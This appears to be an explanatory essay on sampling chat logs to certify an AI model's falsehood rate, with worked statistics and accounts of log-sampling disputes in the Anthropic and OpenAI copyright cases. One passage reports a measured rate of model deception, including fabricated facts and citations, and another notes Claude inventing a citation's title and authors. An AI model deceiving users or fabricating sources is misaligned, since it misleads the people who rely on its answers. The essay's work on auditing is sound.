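# Choosing traffic samples independently when certifying that an AI system is truthful

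## What does a truthfulness certificate claim, and why does it depend on the sample?

A truthfulness certificate would be a public statement by an independent body about how often an AI system tells its users something false. The systems considered here are language models, the programs that write a chatbot's answers. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, certification means a process through which an independent body vouches for an organisation or for its staff, systems or products. Here the body would vouch for the falsehood rate, which is the share of answers in a stated set of traffic that a grader judges false. Traffic means the questions that real users send and the answers they get.

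The developer is the company that runs the model and holds the records of its use. An outside auditor draws a sample of those records and checks it, and a certifier issues the certificate based on the auditor's findings. One organisation can be both auditor and certifier.

Such a certificate might read: "In June 2026, version 4.2 of this model gave false answers in less than 1.5% of the English-language conversations on the developer's consumer chat service." The percentage would have no fixed meaning without the version, the period and the kind of traffic. Developers often change deployed systems. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI products, sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response lists changes that should trigger a new assessment,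 including a new model version and changes to the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation or to the sources from which the system retrieves information.

The kind of traffic matters because a model's error rate depends on the task. The software company Vectara keeps a leaderboard that tests whether models can summarise a document without adding claims that the document does not support. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added such claims at rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in October 2026. The falsehood rate could be very different in a chat service, where people also ask for recipes, poems and help with their spelling.

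The idea of certifying truthfulness comes largely from Evans and colleagues (2021), who argued in *Truthful AI* that society could hold AI systems to more precise standards of truthfulness than it holds people. They proposed institutions to evaluate systems before and after release. Their suggested standard was avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system of its day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Negligence is easier to assess from outside than lying, which requires an intention to deceive that is hard to establish in a machine. Evans and colleagues also warned that political interests might capture the evaluating bodies and use them for censorship. In the online discussion of the paper, one participant suggested that people could opt in to truthfulness standards and choose among competing evaluators. That would weaken the threat of capture,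 but a developer with the same freedom could choose a lenient evaluator.

A certificate also has to specify whether it counts all false statements or only negligent ones. A model that repeats what every reference book printed until last week is wrong but not negligent. Under either definition, graders will make mistakes, and those mistakes have a large effect when the falsehood rate is low. If a grader wrongly marks one true answer in a hundred as false, a model with an actual falsehood rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of almost 3%. Better sampling does not correct this error, so the auditor has to measure the graders' accuracy separately.

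### Certificates on offer today

As of late 2026, no organisation appears to certify an AI system's falsehood rate. The nearest product is AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025 for AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answer questions). In *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reported in May that Fieldguide, which makes AI software for auditors and advisers, had obtained the certification for its agents. Under requirement D002, companies must have outside experts test their products for hallucinations (made-up statements) at least every three months.

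That requirement sets no maximum hallucination rate. Its supporting text, which the compliance website myctrl.tools reproduces in *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, calls for a report on the risks tested, the method, the findings and the progress of repairs. It sets no pass mark and does not mention real conversations. On that wording, a product that hallucinates often could satisfy D002 as long as someone competent had tested it and the company was working on the problem.

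The testing also differs from a sample of ordinary use. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, describes thousands of adversarial prompts, which testers write to provoke failures. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it does not estimate how often the product misleads people who are not trying to break it.

AIUC-1 also lets the company under test choose which agent to submit, with which tools and data, and pick its own auditor, as the cybersecurity executive Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the accompanying insurance. Zeltser likens this to credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear the losses on certified agents. That argument has some force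 for failures that lead to an insurance claim, but probably much less for a wrong answer that a user simply believes.

ISO 42001, for which PwC Canada (2026) began to offer certification in February, covers how a company manages its AI, not how any one system behaves. LRQA, an assurance company, describes a pilot that did produce an error rate. LRQA reviewed the governance of a firm called Krew, while the testing company Coval ran more than 5,000 simulated conversations with Krew's AI agent and found errors in the "low single-digit" basis points, a few per 10,000. That rate applies to the scenarios Coval simulated. Whether Krew's customers met the same rate depends on how closely those scenarios resembled their conversations, which can't be determined from the pilot's figures.

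### What 10,000 records can establish

Suppose a developer has a log, a stored record of prompts and answers, containing 10 million conversations. For simplicity, each conversation has one prompt and one answer. Of these answers, 200,000 (2%) are false, but nobody knows this yet. The certificate requires fewer than 1.5% of answers to be false.

Checking every answer is impractical. At five minutes each, 10 million answers would take one person more than 400 working years. A sample of 10,000 would take one person about five months, or a small team a few weeks.

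In statistics, the population is everything a claim is about, here every conversation that the certificate's wording covers. The sampling frame is the list of records from which the auditor draws. In the honest case the two match, because the log contains every conversation in scope and nothing else. The auditor takes a random sample, in which chance alone picks the records and each one has a known probability of selection. If the auditor draws 10,000 records from 10 million, with equal chances for all, that probability is one in a thousand.

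The chances need not be equal, only known. An auditor with a special interest in medical questions could draw those at one in a hundred and everything else at one in a thousand, and then correct for the imbalance by letting each medical record stand for 100 conversations and each of the others for 1,000. In general,

estimated falsehood rate = (1/N) × Σ (1/πᵢ),

where N is the number of records in the frame, πᵢ is the chance that record i had of entering the sample, and the sum runs over the false answers that the auditor found. With 200 false answers and equal chances of one in a thousand, this comes to 200 × 1,000 / 10,000,000, or 2%.

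The expected number of falsehoods is 2% of 10,000, or 200. The count will vary by chance from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so about two samples in three will contain between 186 and 214 falsehoods.

Suppose the auditor finds 200. The estimate is 2%, with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 1.7% to about 2.3%. The 95% means that if many auditors repeated the audit with fresh samples, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate.

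The whole interval lies above 1.5%, so the model fails. It is very unlikely to pass by luck. To show a rate below 1.5%, the sample would have to contain fewer than 150 falsehoods, which is more than three and a half standard deviations below the expected number and would happen less than once in 5,000 draws.

Precision depends almost entirely on how many records the auditor checks, and hardly at all on the fraction of the log they make up. Checking 10,000 records gives practically the same interval for a log of 10 million as for a log of a billion. To halve the interval's width, the auditor has to check four times as many records.

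Real conversations usually contain several answers, and a model that makes a mistake early may build on it later. An auditor who samples whole conversations therefore gets less independent evidence than the number of answers suggests, and has to widen the interval to allow for this.

The certifier must also decide what counts as showing a rate below 1.5%. If only the estimate has to be below 1.5%, a model with a true rate of 1.6% will pass about one time in five. If the whole interval has to be below 1.5%, the sample can contain at most about 125 falsehoods, and a model with a true rate of 1.4% will usually fail even though it should pass. A larger sample makes both errors less likely. The model in the example fails under either rule.

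### The draw and the list behind it

All of this holds only if every record in scope had a known chance of entering the sample, and the calculation cannot detect when that condition is violated. If the developer's staff choose 10,000 conversations by hand and the auditor finds 100 falsehoods among them, the formula will return 1% with a narrow interval, just as it would for a random sample. Conversations that had no chance of selection are a worse problem. Their πᵢ is zero, so they add nothing to the sum and no weight can correct for their absence. If falsehoods are more common in them than in the other conversations, the estimate will be too low.

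The developer controls the records and wants the certificate, and it has legitimate reasons not to hand over a copy of everything. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the United States' National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists trade secrets and the privacy of the people in the data among the risks of outside access. The agency notes that researchers can probe a public-facing system without special permission, but that full assurance will often require the company's collaboration. Some laws require a degree of access, but in most audits the developer's own staff will run the database from which the sample comes.

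The auditor could write its own questions instead of using the log. The audit in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) did this with four fixed sets of questions, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access in AI auditing, is right that such tests give direct evidence of how a system behaves. But the certificate's percentage is a claim about users, and invented questions do not show what users ask or how often they ask it.

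The auditor needs the traffic log and has to settle both who draws the sample and which records it is drawn from. These are separate problems. If the log is complete but the developer's staff select the records, they can cherry-pick conversations that look good. The auditor can prevent this by making the random selection itself.

Even if the auditor selects conversations perfectly at random, the list they draw from may lack some of the conversations in scope. The interval will then be correct for the list, but the certificate will not describe all the conversations it is meant to cover. Removing records before the draw is called pre-filtering, and a developer may do it without intending to deceive. The AIUC-1 standard recommends that companies avoid retaining outputs that contain sensitive personal information, and suggests they check that outputs are not stored where customers have opted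 out. A developer that follows this advice will have an incomplete log, and the model may have been less truthful in the missing conversations than in the rest.

A remedy for one problem can leave the other unsolved. For example, a developer might publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the log, before the auditor draws the sample. The developer could not then alter a record undetected after learning that the auditor had picked it, but the auditor could not use the code to detect conversations that had never entered the log.

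## How far can hand-picked or filtered traffic distort the result?

Developers already publish error rates for their own users' conversations, and they choose the conversations themselves. OpenAI includes such figures in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows results for its GPT-5 models and two older ones. (Production traffic means real users' conversations.) At least one major incorrect claim appeared in 4.8% of answers from gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it replies, 11.6% from gpt-5-main and 20.6% from the older GPT-4o.

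OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations", according to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Another language model with web access graded the answers. With browsing on, GPT-5.2's error rate was below 1% in each of five fields, including law, tax and current events, which would meet the 1.5% limit in the running example. But the card's account of the test does not explain how OpenAI drew the prompts, how many it used or which weeks they came from, so outsiders cannot check whether they were representative.

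The same card reports that GPT-5.2's rate of deception, which includes making up facts or citations, was 1.6% "in real production traffic". The figure comes from automated monitoring of A/B tests, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares it with the old one. The conversations were real, but they came only from users in the test during the weeks before launch.

By July 2026 OpenAI had changed its method. For GPT-5.6, it measured factual errors on conversations that users had flagged as wrong, which it described as "not a representative slice of all production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, takes the same approach and warns that the error rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use. In October, "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users" was again the only heading under hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)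 and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

The text of the Astra card's section on hallucinations does not give the number of flagged conversations, their dates or how OpenAI chose them. None of this is evidence of manipulation. Testing several models on the same difficult cases is a reasonable way to compare them, and choosing such cases makes the model look worse. OpenAI also publishes unfavourable results. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the 29 October update of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free plan, made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures. Still, a certifier could not calculate a falsehood rate for ordinary traffic from the Astra tests without knowing how much harder the flagged conversations are.

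OpenAI also estimates how a new model will behave by giving it the openings of real conversations and letting it continue them. To check the method, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5 itself and compared the results with the model's actual behaviour. The estimated rates of various kinds of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. An error of that size could turn a falsehood rate of 2% into an estimate of 1.3% or 3%, so a certifier needs the answers that users actually received.

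### What happens when false answers go missing

Suppose a log contains N conversations, a share p of them with false answers, and someone removes a share f of the false answers before the auditor draws the sample. The number of false answers falls from pN to pN(1−f). The log shrinks by the same pfN records, to N(1−pf). The falsehood rate in what remains is

observed rate = p(1−f) / (1−pf).

In the running example, p is 2%. If half the false answers disappear, the log loses 100,000 records, or 1% of its total. The remaining 9.9 million conversations contain 100,000 false answers, a rate of 1.01%. An auditor who then draws 10,000 records perfectly at random should expect about 101 false answers instead of 200. The model passes easily, even under the stricter rule that the whole confidence interval must lie below 1.5%.

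A smaller cut can be enough. Solving the formula for f shows how many false answers have to go to bring the rate down to a limit t:

f = (p−t) / (p(1−t)).

To meet a limit of 1.5%, the developer would have to leave out about a quarter of the false answers. That is roughly 51,000 records, or about one conversation in 200.

Real filters are less exact than this, because they also remove true answers. If g is the share of true answers that the filter removes, then

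observed rate = p(1−f) / [p(1−f) + (1−p)(1−g)].

Removing the same fraction of false and true answers (f = g) does not change the falsehood rate, however large that fraction is. For example, a disk failure that destroys a random third of the records leaves the rate the same. A filter lowers the rate when it removes false answers more often than true ones. Suppose an automated grader marks half the false answers and 1% of the true ones. Discarding everything it marks would lower the observed rate from 2% to 1.02%, almost the same as if it had marked no true answers. Developers that grade their own traffic for research already have tools of this kind.

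### Ways of choosing and filtering

The crudest distortion is cherry-picking. The example log contains 9.8 million true answers, so a developer who could identify them could submit 10,000 without a single falsehood. A milder version is to draw a random sample, look at the result and draw again. This would almost never work for a model whose actual falsehood rate is 2%. But if only the estimate has to be below the limit, a model with an actual rate of 1.6% has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in five attempts. This can happen without any plan to cheat, because a team is more likely to look for a bug in its sampling code, fix something and rerun the test after a disappointing result than after a good one.

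Filtering by topic can distort the result as much as deliberate removal. Suppose one conversation in ten concerns health, law or the news, and the model gives false answers in 8% of those, which accounts for 80,000 of the 200,000 false answers. If the developer leaves these conversations out because they are sensitive, the other 9 million contain 120,000 false answers, a rate of 1.33%, and the model passes. That rate is accurate for the remaining topics, but anyone who relies on the certificate for a medical question will be misled. Removing conversations that contain personal details also filters by topic, because people tend to give such details when they ask about their health or money.

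Complaints could also filter the sample if support staff move disputed conversations into a separate system that the sampling query doesn't search. These conversations contain more errors than average, which is why OpenAI uses them as hard test cases. Removing them may have little effect on the whole log, though, because users can only complain about errors they notice. If users report 10% of the false answers and 0.1% of the true ones, removing every reported conversation lowers the rate of false answers from 2% to 1.8%, and the model still fails.

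It is hard to predict whether excluding safety-flagged conversations will raise or lower the measured falsehood rate. A developer may restrict access to conversations about suicide or weapons, and keep them out of the sample, to protect the people involved. If the model mostly refuses such requests, its replies will contain few factual claims, and excluding them will make the rate look slightly higher. If it gives detailed medical advice, excluding those replies could make the rate look lower.

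The choice of dates can also distort the result. GPT-6 Luna's error rates rose within about three weeks, so a sample from 7 to 28 October would have described a version that free users no longer had by the end of the month. In the running example, suppose traffic is steady and the falsehood rate is 1.2% in the first half of the month and 2.8% in the second. The whole month averages 2% and fails, but the first half passes. A developer might prefer the earlier dates for an innocent reason, such as a change in the logging system halfway through the month. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the dates in advance or sampling from the whole period that the certificate covers.

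A developer can also lower the observed rate by adding easy traffic. Monitoring software might send the same trivial question every few seconds to check that the service is running, and those exchanges could be stored in the same table as real conversations. If A conversations without errors are added to the log, the observed rate becomes pN/(N+A). Bringing the example down to 1.5% takes about 3.3 million of them, roughly 66 times the number of false answers the developer would have to remove for the same effect. Padding on this scale is easier to notice than deletion, but automated traffic can reach it without anyone intending to mislead.

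### Conversations the developer did not keep

Some traffic is missing because the developer promised not to store it. In a copyright case against OpenAI, the court wanted to know whether deletion had changed what the remaining logs showed. A proposed order in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft Corporation* (Southern District of New York, 2025) refers to conversations that OpenAI does not retain because it honours users' deletions, and distinguishes ChatGPT's temporary chats from ordinary ones. Keeping such promises is good practice for privacy, but it means that users' choices partly decide what the auditor can sample.

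Nobody can say in advance how users' deletions affect the falsehood rate. People may delete a conversation because the answer was useless, which would make the remaining log look better than the service was. They may also delete it because the subject was private, whether or not the answer was right. If private subjects are often medical or legal, and the model makes more mistakes on those, the effect would again favour the developer.

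Business customers can have different terms. Many companies' software sends questions directly to a model through an application programming interface (API). *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a third-party profile of the model for buyers, notes that OpenAI offers a business associate addendum for eligible API services used with zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring. US health-privacy law requires this kind of agreement when an outside company handles patients' information. With zero retention, the developer does not keep the prompts and answers, so some of the questions missing from an API log may come from hospitals and insurers, where a false answer could do particular harm.

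Users on different plans may also be talking to different models. According to Infobae, users who are on the free and Go plans or not logged in get GPT-6 Luna, while Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they reach their message limit. In the previous generation, OpenAI found that its larger models tended to make fewer factual errors than its smaller ones, which included Luna. If the same is true of GPT-6, a log of only Plus and Pro conversations would probably give a lower falsehood rate than a log of all ChatGPT traffic.

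A simple calculation shows how much a missing class of traffic could matter. If a share m of the traffic is missing and the remaining log has a falsehood rate q, the missing part needs a rate of

r = (t − (1−m)q) / m

to bring the whole up to the limit t. Suppose a log shows 1.2%, comfortably under 1.5%, but lacks a fifth of the conversations in scope. The model would deserve to fail if the rate in the missing fifth were 2.7% or more. That is a little over twice the rate in the rest, and topics can easily differ by more than that. If only 1% of the traffic were missing, its rate would have to be above 31% to change the outcome, and the certifier could reasonably worry less.

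When an honest developer can't produce part of its traffic, it can narrow the claim. A certificate for "stored conversations on the free and paid consumer plans" covers less than one for "ChatGPT", but an auditor can support it. The auditor would need the retention terms that applied to each product during the period, since a developer can change them, and the certifier would need to print the exclusions next to the percentage. A developer that chooses the scope after seeing its internal error rates could pick the part of its business that passes, so the certifier should settle the scope before anyone measures the rate.

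### Why a larger sample or a closer look does not help

If the developer has already removed half the false answers from the log, an auditor who suspects a problem will make matters worse by checking more records. The table gives the results auditors would typically get from the filtered log when the true rate of false answers in the full traffic is 2%.

| Records checked | False answers expected | 95% confidence interval |
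|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | 0.81% to 1.21% |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 0.95% to 1.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,101 | 0.99% to 1.03% |

As the sample grows, the interval narrows around 1.01%, and 2% falls outside it each time. A sample of 1,000 would typically contain about ten falsehoods, and its interval would still extend above 1.5%, so a cautious certifier might withhold certification. Checking more records removes that doubt but doesn't bring the estimate closer to the true rate.

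The auditor could instead check the sample for signs of selection, for example by comparing its mix of topics, languages and hours of the day with totals from another source. This can catch clumsy filtering. Suppose health questions make up a tenth of all traffic and the developer removes 100,000 false answers from that topic alone. A sample of 10,000 will then contain about 909 health questions instead of 1,000, which is three standard deviations too few. An auditor who knows the true share would probably notice.

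More careful selection would pass the test. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed that a deliberately chosen subset can look representative and still mislead, so an auditor needs to control how a sample is drawn as well as inspect it. In the running example, if at least 1% of the answers in every topic are false, the developer could remove 1% of each topic's records, all of them false answers. Every topic would keep its share of the log, so the auditor's comparison would not detect the removal.

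## What happened when courts ordered AI companies to sample their chat logs?

Unlike an outside auditor, a judge can make a developer open its logs. In two American copyright lawsuits, judges have ordered AI companies to give their opponents random samples of real users' conversations. The suits are not about truthfulness, but the two sides fought over much of what a developer and an auditor would have to agree on, including the number of records, the dates they come from and who may search them.

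The orders came during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence. A magistrate judge usually rules on disputes at this stage, and the losing party can take its objections to the district judge in charge of the case.

### Five million records from Claude

In October 2023, Concord Music Group and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They alleged that Anthropic had trained Claude on the lyrics of 500 of their songs and that Claude reproduced those lyrics for users. The possible evidence included hundreds of millions of records of Claude prompts and answers from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024.

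Both sides accepted that evidence of what people typically ask Claude could be relevant, but searching all the chat logs was impractical. In the *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* of 25 March 2025, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California told Anthropic to produce a representative sample. The sample had to cover the periods before and after the suit began and include the prompt for every answer. She also barred Anthropic from arguing that the sample did not represent the six months it covered. She left the size to the parties, who could not agree on one.

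By the time Concord Music Group and Anthropic filed their *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025), the publishers wanted 24.5 million records and Anthropic was offering 1 million. Chen (2025), an Anthropic data scientist, calculated Anthropic's figure in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* using a standard formula for rare events.

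If a share p of all records has some property, the margin of error from a random sample of n records is z√(p(1−p)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a rare event, a margin in percentage points is not much use. A margin of 0.1 points is precise when the rate is 2% and worthless when it is 0.006%. Chen therefore used the relative error e, which is the margin as a fraction of p. Setting z√(p(1−p)/n) equal to e × p and solving for n gives

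n = z²(1−p) / (e²p).

The parties used p = 0.00006, or six requests for lyrics in every 100,000 records. The publishers accepted this figure only for the sake of the calculation. With z = 1.96, the formula becomes about 64,023 divided by e².

| Relative error | Records needed | Lyrics requests expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Anthropic's proposal) | 1,024,365 | 61 |
| 11.3% (the court's choice) | 5,013,926 | 301 |
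| 5% (the publishers' proposal) | 25,609,130 | 1,537 |

The formula gives about a million more records for 5% than the publishers asked for. Their 24.5 million corresponds to an error of 5.1%.

The last column shows why the numbers are so large. The precision of an estimate for a rare event depends on how many cases turn up in the sample. If a sample is expected to contain 300 requests, the actual count will vary by about 17 from one draw to the next. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 11.3% of 300.

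Falsehoods in the running example occur at a rate of 2%, which is over 300 times the rate of lyrics requests in this calculation. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 records has a relative error of 13.7%, and about 14,700 records would match the court's 11.3%. A certifier would need millions of records only if it were measuring a rare kind of falsehood. If the model invented a medicine dose in six conversations out of 100,000, for example, the certifier would again need 5 million records, or would have to sample medical questions at a much higher rate than the rest.

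The publishers argued that a single rate for lyrics requests was too simple because some of the evidence they wanted was much rarer, such as a lyrics request that they attributed to an Anthropic founder. Anthropic replied that the publishers had changed their story. Their complaint had described "literally millions" of records containing the word "lyric", but now they were treating such requests as rare as lightning strikes. Anthropic had a point about consistency, but both descriptions could be true, because a record containing the word "lyric" is not necessarily a request for one of the publishers' songs.

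The parties also disagreed about which dates to sample. The publishers proposed taking records from fixed days before and after they filed their complaint. Chen objected that people use Claude differently at weekends, that the number of users was growing fast, and that the days around the filing could include unusual activity, such as tests by the publishers' own agents. A certifier would have good reason to raise the same objections.

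On 23 May 2025, van Keulen set the sample size in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). The experts on both sides had testified that any relative error between 10% and 25% would be statistically valid. She chose about 11.3%, which gave a sample of 5 million prompts with their answers. Anthropic had to randomly draw half from the period up to 18 October 2023, when the complaint was filed, and half from after that date.

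She also struck out the paragraph of Chen's declaration that defended the 25% margin. It cited a real article but gave the wrong title and authors. Claude had made up both when Anthropic's lawyers asked it to format the reference, and the lawyers' manual check missed the mistake. Graders in a truthfulness audit would have to catch this kind of error.

Taking half the sample from each period makes it harder to estimate a rate for the whole six months. The first period lasted 27 days and the second 156, so if traffic had been steady, a record from the first period would have been nearly six times as likely to enter the sample as one from the second. Since Claude's user base was growing, the real difference was probably larger. A simple average of the 5 million pooled records would therefore give September and October 2023 far too much weight. Analysts can correct for this by weighting the records,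 but only if they know how many records each period contained. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. With steady traffic and the same rate in both periods, the relative error for the whole six months would be about 14% rather than 11.3%.

Anthropic suspected the publishers of showing only the evidence that suited them. The publishers had produced the 4,659 prompts and answers from their own investigation that they relied on in court. Anthropic wanted the rest, arguing that these successes would mean little if each had taken hundreds of failed attempts. Van Keulen refused because the law protects a legal team's private preparations for a case, though she left Anthropic free to make a narrower request later. A certifier has no such reason for secrecy, so an auditor that writes test questions should publish how many it asked. Otherwise, the developer can fairly make the same complaint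 as Anthropic.

### Did deleted chats differ from the ones OpenAI kept?

The second case, *In re OpenAI*, combines suits by authors and news organisations in the federal court in Manhattan. The New York Times sued in December 2023. The Center for Investigative Reporting, the Intercept, the publisher Ziff Davis, and the Daily News and its sister papers also sued. The news organisations (the "News Plaintiffs") allege that ChatGPT reproduces or closely summarises their articles. OpenAI's logs could show how often it does this for real users, but OpenAI does not keep temporary chats or conversations that users delete.

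At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang raised the possibility that someone who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall might delete the conversation to avoid trouble, which would make the remaining logs misleading. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. Three days later, in an order published as *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), she refused OpenAI's request to reconsider and asked the parties to suggest how to find out whether the deleted conversations differed in relevant ways from the rest.

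In the June draft order on the docket of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, OpenAI proposed comparing two random samples of American consumer traffic from 14 April to 14 May 2025. One would come from all conversations, the other only from those that were neither temporary nor deleted by the user. Each would contain 5 million rows, a size taken from the Concord case. OpenAI would search the prompts in both samples for the news organisations' names and web addresses and for the word "paywall", then give its opponents a count of the hits for each term. If the counts did not differ materially, Wang's order to keep everything would lapse.

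The idea suits a certifier well, but the design is weak because the sample from all conversations consists mostly of ones OpenAI would have kept anyway, which dilutes any difference. Suppose a share m of traffic is deleted or temporary, with a hit rate d, and the rest has a hit rate h. The rate in all traffic is then (1−m)h + md, which exceeds the rate in kept traffic by only m(d−h).

Suppose deleted and temporary chats make up 10% of traffic and are twice as likely as the rest to produce a hit. If hits in the kept traffic were as rare as the lyrics requests in Concord, the kept sample would contain about 300 and the all-traffic sample about 330. Chance alone would make the gap between the two counts vary by about 25, so the analysts would usually miss a real difference. If OpenAI had drawn its second sample only from deleted and temporary chats, the counts would have been about 300 and 600,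 and the difference would have been obvious. The names of well-known newspapers probably appear more often than requests for lyrics, which would make a difference easier to detect even with an all-traffic sample, but sampling the two groups separately takes no more work.

In a truthfulness audit, the separate samples could be small. If the falsehood rate were 2% in the kept conversations and 4% in the deleted ones, 10,000 records from each would typically contain 200 and 400 falsehoods. According to the news organisations, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company holds even conversations marked for deletion for 30 days. An auditor would have to test them within that time, and would be analysing conversations that users had asked the company to delete. Wang had made clear that she had no interest in giving the deleted data itself to the news organisations, and OpenAI's draft gave them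 only the counts. A certifier could also ask for only the counts, but it would then be relying on the developer to run the search or the automated grader honestly.

OpenAI did carry out a comparison, though it may have differed in detail from the June draft, which is unsigned. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) describe a sampling exercise that OpenAI performed on its 30-day store under an order Wang gave on 29 May 2025. The motion gives the result, but it is blacked out in the public version, so the public can't tell whether deletion distorted OpenAI's logs.

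### Who may search the sample

While that dispute went on, the parties negotiated over a much larger sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The news organisations asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, arguing that the cost of retrieving the logs and removing personal details rose with every record. The news organisations accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. At the rate from the Concord case, the relative error is 5.7% with 20 million records and 2.3% with 120 million, so the smaller sample was enough for most purposes, provided it was fair.

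In October 2025, OpenAI changed its position, proposing to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. Its lawyers argued in November that the rest were irrelevant and private. In its objection to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) asserted that, by the news organisations' own admission, only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, could support their case. In a letter of 12 November, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

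In the Concord case, Anthropic also had to search the full six months of records for the 500 songs, and the results depended heavily on how the search was done. For titles distinctive enough to serve as search terms, the publishers wanted every record that contained both the title and the word "lyrics". Anthropic wanted the two within five words of each other. Van Keulen agreed that the publishers' version would return too much, but Anthropic's would have missed some relevant prompts, so she chose 20 words, a compromise the publishers had offered. Anthropic's search index also skipped common words such as "me", "you" and "the" by default, which made a title like "With You" nearly useless as a search term. The parties had to agree on separate searches for 183 titles containing common words.

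A truthfulness auditor would be worse off with a developer's search results, because false answers share no particular words. The developer would have to run an automated grader and hand over the answers it marked as false. A grader that missed half the false answers would halve the apparent rate, much as a filter on the log would, and the auditor could not find the missed answers without seeing the records the grader had not flagged.

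Wang's *Order* (2025) of 7 November rejected OpenAI's proposal and required it to hand over all 20 million conversations after removing personal details. She wrote that this was appropriate whether or not OpenAI had earlier agreed to it, because de-identification and an existing court order restricting the use of the data protected users' privacy. She also pointed out that OpenAI had relied on the Concord formula for its sample size but had not explained why it should ignore van Keulen's later direction in that case that Anthropic hand over its whole sample. OpenAI's lawyers replied that they had cited Concord only in a dispute about sample size.

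On 2 December, Wang declined to reconsider. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives as one of her reasons that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could also be relevant, since they might support OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In an updated objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the scale of the disclosure broke the rule that discovery must be proportionate. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld both of Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He accepted how she had balanced privacy against relevance, and found that OpenAI had cited no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

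The commentary in the National Law Review points out that when one side controls the search tool, the index and the rules for a match, the other side may argue that it cannot check whether the results are complete or test a different idea. This is the most important issue for an auditor, but Stein's decision does not rest on it, so the decision is only weak support for a general right to search. It did leave the news organisations with the records, which they could search as they liked.

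In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and news articles. They appear to be two existing collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had assembled for its own work on the problem. OpenAI had opposed producing them, describing them as incomplete and unrepresentative. If that description is accurate, a certifier could not use them to estimate how often ChatGPT repeats articles in ordinary traffic, and their larger number would not make them better for this purpose than the 20 million. They could still show that ChatGPT sometimes repeated articles without the filter.

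### The dispute over what OpenAI handed over

On 9 July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for its conduct during discovery. Much of their motion concerns logs that OpenAI deleted or altered. Unless otherwise stated, the claims about OpenAI in this paragraph and the next four are their allegations.

They allege that after The New York Times sued, OpenAI deleted billions of consumer conversations and almost all its API logs, and compressed tens of billions more into a form that nobody could search. They say that OpenAI kept deleting after Wang's order of 13 May 2025, and that the deletions affected the sample itself. More than a million of the selected conversations disappeared between the agreement on 20 million conversations and their delivery, and OpenAI replaced them with others. It replaced a further 731,402 because of what its lawyers called a processing error.

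According to the motion, the total is about 10% of the sample. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the motion counts the second group as 5%, although 731,402 is 3.7% of 20 million. In the running example, where the true falsehood rate is 2%, losing a tenth of the records would bring the measured rate below the 1.5% limit only if the lost records had a falsehood rate above 6.5%, more than four times the rate in the rest. That would be a large difference, but users do not delete records at random, and Wang had suspected that their deletions distorted the logs.

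The news organisations say the replacements also left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages to answer a question, which is when it was most likely to draw on their current articles. Losing such conversations from a truthfulness audit could make the developer's system look less truthful than it is, if answers based on web pages contain fewer errors than answers from the model's memory.

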